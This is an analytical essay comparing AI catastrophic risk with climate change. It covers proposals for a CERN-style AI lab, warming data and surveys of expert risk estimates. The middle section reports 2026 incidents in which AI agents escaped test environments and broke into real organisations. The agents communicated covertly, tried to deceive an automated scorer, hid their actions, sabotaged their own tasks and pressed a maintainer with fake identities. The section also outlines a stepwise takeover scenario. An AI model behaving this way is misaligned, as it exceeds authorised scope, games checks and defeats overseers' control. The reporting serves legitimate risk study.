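# Treating AI risk as seriously as climate change, and the case for an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN

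## The comparison with climate change and the proposal for a laboratory

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Since 2023 a number of AI researchers and company heads have argued that governments should take this risk as seriously as climate change. Some have also proposed a multinational research laboratory modelled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, where states jointly fund experiments in particle physics. People often put the two ideas forward together, but one can accept either and reject the other.

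The best-known statement of both the comparison and the proposal came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. He gave an interview to *The Guardian* in October 2023, about a week before the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying that governments should treat the dangers of AI "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He argued that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate and were now living with the consequences, and that the world could not risk the same delay with AI. Although he thought AI might prove one of the most beneficial technologies ever invented, he worried about bioweapons and, above all, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI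 that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks.

Hassabis named three existing bodies as models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments and does no research of its own. He then wanted an equivalent of CERN to carry out research on AI safety. Finally, he hoped for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear material. Each would require more of governments than the one before. They would have to provide some experts' time and accept an awkward report every few years for a body like the IPCC, fund one like CERN for decades, and let in inspectors from one like the IAEA.

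Of the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, only the IPCC deals with climate change. CERN comes from physics and the IAEA from nuclear policy, so the climate comparison, even if fully accepted, is not by itself an argument for a laboratory.

### How Hassabis's position changed

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement seemed very hard to reach: "Just look at climate," he said in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, which critics already thought too weak. Hassabis had used climate policy in 2023 to warn against waiting, but he now used it to show how hard it is to get nations to agree. He repeated the point in London that June, calling international cooperation essential,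 since so many countries research AI or host its data centres, but "quite difficult" in the present political climate, according to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*.

By the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis was asking for urgent research into the threats from AI, particularly malicious use and the loss of human control. Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government firmly opposed global governance of AI. When Hassabis was asked whether he could slow his company down to give researchers more time, he answered that it was only one participant among many.

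Hassabis published his most detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026. It starts with a standards body in the United States for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at the time. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Companies would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for cyber, biological and other dangers, and to test how well each model's safeguards resisted attempts to get round them. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s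 Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the testers found major risks. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds the same outline as Hassabis's in the proposals of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who head rival companies: outside testing before release, a body that can restrict dangerous models, and American leadership of something with international reach. The international reach is the weak point. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that Hassabis's plan gives foreign developers only one reason to comply, access to the American market, and that China had recently called for a global organisation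 open to every country. Hassabis seems to think an American start would lead to shared standards later. According to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), he compared the body's eventual role to that of the IAEA in private talks with other company heads, and has been pressing the idea since giving up the day-to-day running of DeepMind.

Hassabis continued to call for a standards body after the summer's hacking incidents, in which AI agents broke into company networks. In September he called Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development "the right path forward", as quoted in NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen": Rishi Sunak Backs Calls To Slow Advanced AI Race* (2026), and referred back to his own proposal for a standards body. At a conference in Dublin in October, he described the incidents as early warnings from systems that are not yet very powerful. He also said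 that some sort of international standards body would eventually be necessary, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026).

Between 2023 and 2026, Hassabis developed the testing and inspecting part of his list into a detailed plan. He also continued to support the laboratory. In February 2025 he publicly advocated "a kind of CERN for AGI", and he has said that he sometimes talks about setting up an international equivalent of CERN for AI. In the July essay he still favours international collaboration on safety, but under the plan, as ITPro describes it, the frontier companies would be asked to fund safety research adequately themselves, which is very different from creating a CERN. His remarks in favour of a joint laboratory span several years, but they are much less detailed than his plan for a standards body.

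### Three claims inside one comparison

"As seriously as climate change" is a recommendation about how governments should behave, but press coverage soon turned it into a claim about how dangerous AI is. Three days after DailyAI's report, Das (2023), in *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, reported in the headline that Hassabis believes AI is "as dangerous as climate change", and in the opening sentence that he believes it is "almost as dangerous". IBTimes UK's headline had him calling the two risks similar. At least three claims need separate evidence: that the risks are similar in size, that they have a similar structure, and that they deserve a similar institutional response.

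Size is a matter of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × loss

Suppose, for illustration, that AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll would be 80 million deaths, the same as from a slower disaster that was certain to kill 80 million. Few people would regard the two as equivalent, because the slower disaster would leave survivors to rebuild and learn from it. The expected toll also doesn't show where the probability came from. For climate change, researchers can start from measured temperatures and a well-understood physical mechanism. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so a probability for one has to come from smaller incidents, tests of existing models and expert judgement. To show that the two risks are similar in size, researchers would therefore need estimates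 of both over the same period, on the same scale of harm and with the same assumptions about what governments do in the meantime. They would also need to show that the AI estimates are more than guesses.

AI could deserve as much attention as climate change even if it is the smaller risk. If governments have already spent heavily on one problem and hardly anything on another, the next million may do more good on the neglected one. But a very large risk is a poor reason for a large budget, at least until someone has a promising idea for reducing it.

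AI risk and climate change are hard to address for many of the same reasons. A stable climate is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so each country is tempted to let others pay. Protection from an AI catastrophe would also be a public good, and in both cases harm crosses borders and waiting may make the remedy more expensive. But warming depends on the total emissions of all countries, so a single country that refuses to cut weakens the common effort without ruining it. If one badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself, a single holdout might be enough to cause one. An agreement on AI should be easier to reach in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models, while almost everyone burns fuel. AI is also a clearer case of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools serve both protective and harmful ends.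 Hassabis made this point to Axios in Paris when he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing a general technology.

One could test the claim that AI risk and climate change have a similar structure by comparing who causes the harm and who suffers it, how much a country gains by staying out of an agreement, and how much harm each year of delay does. A close match would be bad news for supporters of cooperation, since it would suggest that AI policy will struggle as climate policy has. Hassabis himself drew this inference in 2025.

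Whether the two risks deserve similar institutions depends on what is missing. If governments disagree about the facts, a panel like the IPCC might help. If nobody knows how to keep very capable systems under control, more research is needed, and a laboratory makes sense. If the knowledge exists but companies and states do not trust one another to apply it, rules and inspectors are needed. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this last view. It openly assumes that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research, and it favours binding limits followed by an agency like the IAEA. Hassabis's July essay offers some support for the opposite premise, saying that progress at the frontier is outrunning anyone's understanding of the technology. If he is right, nobody yet knows how to write the standards that inspectors would check. The relevant evidence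 concerns what currently holds AI safety back, and whether the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA achieved what their founders wanted and under what conditions.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN appeals to scientists. *CERN for AI*, an online overview, opens with a researcher's confession that he looks "with envy" at its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. But the CERN label now covers projects that have little in common. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has reportedly counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use it, and found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial companies, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way of securing computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. These findings deserve some caution because they come second hand, from a reply in the discussion of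 *A CERN for AI is a distraction* whose author admits writing it with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

Baldi (2024), for example, wants a very large computing facility for university scientists. He argues that small groups of elite universities sharing centres that cost 10 to 100 million dollars would fall at least ten times short of the necessary scale, and he cites CERN's Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as proof that science can organise larger projects. He is asking mostly for compute, the specialised chips and running time that researchers need to train, run or study AI models.

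Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented the Union's planned "AI gigafactories", computing centres for researchers and companies, as the fulfilment of the CERN vision, according to Science|Business. She described them as a public-private partnership, which irritated some of the researchers who had campaigned for a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the features of CERN that CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, considers essential: a treaty between governments, independence from industry and from any single state, purely public funding, and a governing council to which each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate. A partnership with private investors does not meet these criteria. CAIRNE's own use of the name has also been criticised. EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for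 large international science projects* records a controversy over it among European AI researchers and some sociologists of science. The press list in *CERN for AI*, from CLAIRE (an earlier name for CAIRNE), includes a 2023 letter to the *Financial Times* dismissing talk of a CERN for AI as rhetoric.

Other proposals are for an institution that builds powerful models itself. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European organisation that would work alongside existing companies, giving leading researchers ample resources to build trustworthy AI. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging the frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a still more centralised scheme, in which all frontier training takes place in one facility. A separate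 agency would supervise how that facility shares its models, and only countries that accepted verifiable rules on safe computing could import large numbers of chips. Proposals under the name of CERN therefore differ greatly in what governments would have to support, from an additional developer to a sole one.

Another group wants a laboratory for safety research. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models and study their risks (Britain's now has "security" in its name), but that no single global institution promotes or conducts research on safer AI. Hassabis fits loosely in this group. In 2023 he spoke of a CERN for AI safety, which IBTimes UK took to mean an organisation that oversees research around the world. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* also quotes him asking for a "CERN for AGI"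 to coordinate safety research, a phrase that could easily be mistaken for a plan to build AGI. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a project for a course on AI governance, Darryl Wright complained that many of the proposals leave unclear whether they aim to make AI safer or more capable.

The most important distinction in judging the proposals is between a joint safety laboratory and a joint frontier laboratory. A joint safety laboratory is an international organisation, funded by several states, that does only AI safety research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliable, hard to misuse and responsive to human control, and on measuring whether they are. A joint frontier laboratory is an international organisation that trains frontier models itself, with safety as a stated aim. The safety laboratory would depend on model access, which is permission to test or inspect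 a developer's model. This access can range from sending the model questions to examining its internal parameters. Without the companies' cooperation, the laboratory might have no current models to study. A frontier laboratory would have its own models, but it would need far more compute and could itself become a source of the danger it was set up to reduce.

The boundary between safety research and the development of more capable AI is not perfectly sharp. A safety laboratory may have to train sizeable models to experiment on them, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Some of the laboratory's results would have dual use however carefully its founders wrote the charter.

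## Warming records and AI incidents

The instrumental record of the Earth's temperature covers 177 years, while most of the direct evidence that AI agents will act outside the limits their operators set comes from a few months of 2026. An AI agent here means a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human intervention.

### Measured warming and its causes

From January to September 2026, the Earth's average surface temperature was about 1.47 °C above its 1850–1900 level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), released at the start of this year's UN climate conference. The figure for the whole year will probably be higher, because a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, is releasing heat from the ocean. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, measured 1.75 °C for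 October and put the chance of the full-year figure exceeding 1.5 °C at over 99%, as 潘 reports in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (2026).

One hot year is weak evidence of the long-term trend, so climate scientists also estimate how much of the warming people have caused. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, compared with observed warming of 1.39 °C. The estimate is the average of three statistical methods that separate the effects of greenhouse gases, other human influences and natural factors. The sun and volcanoes together account for about 0.04 °C. At the current rate of 0.27 °C per decade, human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

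Scientists can measure each step between emissions and temperature. In 2024 people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, mainly by burning fossil fuels, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 426.8 in 2025, according to WMO figures in The New Indian Express' *2026 to be one of four warmest years on record* (2026). The extra gas slows the escape of heat to space, so the planet takes in more energy than it releases. Without human influence this imbalance should be close to zero, Piers Forster told the University of Leeds. The ocean absorbs about 90% of the surplus, as WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) notes, and the rest warms the land and air and melts ice. IGCC (2026), the team behind these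 indicators, calls the imbalance "the closest thing we have to a master gauge of climate change" in its brief for policymakers.

What scientists know less precisely is how strongly temperature responds. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Because each doubling has roughly the same effect, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is approximately

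warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration now ÷ concentration before industry)

Today's CO2 concentration is 1.54 times the preindustrial level, or about 0.62 of a doubling. If it stayed there for centuries, the formula gives a best estimate of about 1.9 °C of warming, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.5 °C. That range is wide for anyone planning sea walls, but the uncertainty is about how much warming occurs, since its direction and mechanism are known.

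For policy, a simpler relation is often enough. Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues use this to work out how much more people can emit and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. They start from average human-caused warming of 1.24 °C in 2016–2025 and set aside 0.10 °C for other gases and particles, which leaves 0.16 °C, equivalent to about 360 billion tonnes. They then subtract emissions since the middle of that decade and a small allowance for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or a little over three years of emissions at current rates.

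AI adds to these emissions through the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.3% of the global total. AI accounted for only part of this, but the agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, mostly because of AI.

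Tying a particular disaster to emissions takes a further step. Researchers estimate how often an event of that severity occurs in today's climate, then use models and older records to estimate how often it would have occurred without human influence. The share of the risk that people added is

attributable share = 1 − (probability without human influence ÷ probability now)

If a heatwave now comes once in 10 years and would have come once in 50 without human-caused warming, that warming accounts for 80% of the current risk. World Weather Attribution, a network of climate scientists, used this approach on the June 2021 heatwave in western North America and concluded that it would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming. The method works best for heat and less well for storms or local downpours, which models simulate poorly. Attributing deaths also requires a model of how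 many people die at each temperature. The WMO's preliminary figure of more than 30,000 excess deaths from European heatwaves, drought and wildfires, for instance, is a count of deaths above the normal number, including any that would have happened in a cooler climate.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills at the time.

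OpenAI and two independent organisations investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published their findings on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

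The independent investigators came from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up unauthorised ways to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

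The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. Cotra found that they already had a general way to get the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could deceive it about how they had obtained the answers. Some let their own task fail in order to collect information for the others. Agents disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues examined.

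OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a simulation. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. Anthropic carried out the review with Irregular and said that it was discussing an independent one with METR.

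The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own case on 28 July, when its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI investigated the matter itself, found no evidence of resulting harm, and said it intended to work with METR on an outside review.

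### What the incidents are evidence of

These cases show that current systems sometimes exceed their authorised scope and, in doing so, can break into real organisations or try to deceive real people. It is unclear from them how often this happens. About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, a nearly two thousandfold difference that must be due in large part to the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Its 10 runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

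A tonne of carbon dioxide adds a known amount of warming on average, whoever emits it, but no comparable law relates the number of agents in a break-in to the probability of a catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review by experts from Chinese and international institutions, treats misuse, false information and threats to critical systems as risks that have already caused harm. It describes catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood in terms of the conditions that could trigger them".

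The incidents can be read as engineering failures, and much of the evidence supports that reading. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's aims depart from its developer's. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Better isolation of the test machines and live monitoring might have prevented every case it found, and it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its exercises. If these measures work, the incidents resemble early boiler explosions, which were dangerous and worth investigating but did not mean that steam power would escape human control.

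Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and some of its own findings fit it badly. In four runs its older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. At AISI, errors in the instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never meant. A system that behaves this way can do damage without hostile intentions. Calling the problem an "engineering failure" also doesn't rule out an "alignment failure"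 if the unsolved engineering problem is how to build a system that respects limits nobody thought to write down.

Those who take the incidents more seriously reply that small failures are the only early evidence of such a risk, and that waiting for a catastrophe would mean failing to prevent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Because evidence about AI risks emerges slowly while capabilities advance quickly, acting early may entrench useless measures, but waiting may leave people exposed. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

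This reply is right about what data are available, but it doesn't settle how much we can infer from them. Aviation investigators learn from near misses because they have also studied crashes and know how one turns into the other. For an AI takeover, the intermediate steps are conjecture. Cotra, who sets them out more explicitly than most, expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, gain control of its AI development, and finally seize power from governments that had come to depend on its systems. If, purely for illustration, each of these four steps has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 6%. At 90% per step, it is about 66%. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence about the first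 step, since it showed coordination and concealment on a scale that surprised even a specialist. It is much weaker evidence about the last two, where experts estimating the probability of AI catastrophe have to rely mostly on judgement.

Better investigations would narrow the uncertainty about causes. METR says outsiders need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. The World Internet Conference review found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The review's definition of an AI incident requires an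 actual consequence, such as injury or loss of property, so AISI's case might not qualify. Climate scientists, by contrast, have over 40 global datasets, although Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten some of the satellite and ocean measurements.

### Gradual warming, sudden capabilities and the possibility of recall

Human-caused warming has followed a fairly steady path, despite unusually hot years, so people can measure it as it builds. AI capability can change abruptly when a developer releases a new model. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Even if average scores rise smoothly, a new model may have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable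 risk with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the five other models in none.

A new model may also behave better than the last. The most recent of the three models in Anthropic's cases, an internal research model, was the only one to stop when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases. Even so, a jump in either direction makes last year's safety record a worse guide to this year's model than last year's temperature is to this year's climate.

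The other large difference is in what people can undo. Removing carbon dioxide from the air later might reverse a small overshoot of a temperature limit, but Forster and colleagues note that this is less dependable for larger ones. The WMO considers ocean warming irreversible over centuries to millennia, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026).

A developer can withdraw a closed model, which runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. But anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot delete them, and any dangerous ability discovered later is already in circulation. In this respect releasing weights resembles emitting carbon dioxide, except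 that a single release may be enough to do the damage.

Withdrawing a closed model doesn't reverse what it has already done, and someone has to notice the problem first. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July.

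## Expert and public estimates of the two risks

AI Impacts, a research project, has collected AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic AI risk since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked similar questions of forecasters with strong track records, and the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risks from AI and climate change on the same scale.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of its survey, of which the 2023 round had the most respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from that year by 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. To see how much wording mattered, they gave each respondent one of three questions about catastrophe. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances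 causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second replaced AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third kept AI advances but set a limit of 100 years.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
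| Loss of human control, no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, but only 5% for an AI catastrophe from any cause. These medians look inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the possible causes and can't be more probable than all of them together. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them choose 10% or more. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, which was enough to double the median.

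AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, had a response rate of 10% and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the question about AI advances with no time limit, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers had become only somewhat more worried. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%.

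Individual answers varied widely, with the middle half of respondents ranging from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of the probabilities, but respondents agreed more on what to do. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more AI safety research. The researchers split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% most optimistic about faster progress, 34% about slower progress and 29% about the current speed.

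*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The 2026 hacking incidents may have changed some minds. But the two results don't establish a trend, because the earlier AI Impacts survey asked which pace would make people most optimistic, not which policy they supported.

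Even researchers who take catastrophe seriously may worry more about other things. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% to 46% for two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

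### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Nine in ten invited researchers did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying participants and revealing little about the topic beforehand, and they found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners can't account for the results. Most respondents are therefore experts in building AI, with no special knowledge of how it might cause a catastrophe.

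Grace and colleagues found that people in their sample who were more familiar with the arguments gave higher estimates of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Sceptics may give lower estimates because they haven't studied the problem, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to spend years reading about it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

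How respondents are selected can greatly affect survey results. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and it answered more than two years after the researchers did.

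For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland sought out specialists. Nearly all of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the panel judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue, and five if reasonable countermeasures are taken. The forecasts run to 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

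A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of extinction risk. The researchers also warned against adding the figures together, because the categories overlap. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years.

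### Forecasters and their track records

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months making and debating predictions. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a few years. FRI recruited volunteers, so the tournament has no response rate comparable to that of a mailed survey. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100.

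Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the AI risk was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of argument did little to narrow this roughly eightfold gap. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk put the AI risk at 2%, and general experts on existential risk put it at 4.75%. The sample included so few AI experts that the 95% interval around their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. Around four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, so selection probably explains part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

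The superforecasters' records are a reason to give their answer extra weight, but success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction. The superforecasters also did badly on some of the tournament's short-term AI questions. In 2025 FRI reported that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, while experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error doesn't prove that the superforecasters underestimated the danger, but it weakens the case for preferring their figure.

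FRI's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for repeated forecasts and scores them as results come in. It began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In late spring 2026, FRI asked them for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg calls the panel the best such effort it knows of. It says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone and that the answer is "probably not", but that the odds are still worryingly high.

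Superforecasters no longer look like the cautious group on how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

### AI and climate change on one scale

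Most surveys of AI risk don't ask about climate change, but Ord estimated both risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He defined an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

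His sample is one person, and he warned that the true risks could easily be three times higher or lower. The AI figure starts from roughly an even chance that AI surpasses people at almost every task this century. To arrive at 1 in 10, the chance of catastrophe once that happens must be about 1 in 5:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord looked for a way extreme warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable but found none convincing. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change mostly allows for mechanisms that scientists may have missed. He also treated warming as a source of conflict and instability that could make other catastrophes more likely.

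Ord's hundredfold difference applies only to the worst outcomes. Climate change could kill tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and his comparison gives those deaths almost no weight. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1 °C, and about 9 million if policy limits warming to 2.4 °C. He mainly counted deaths caused directly by temperature.

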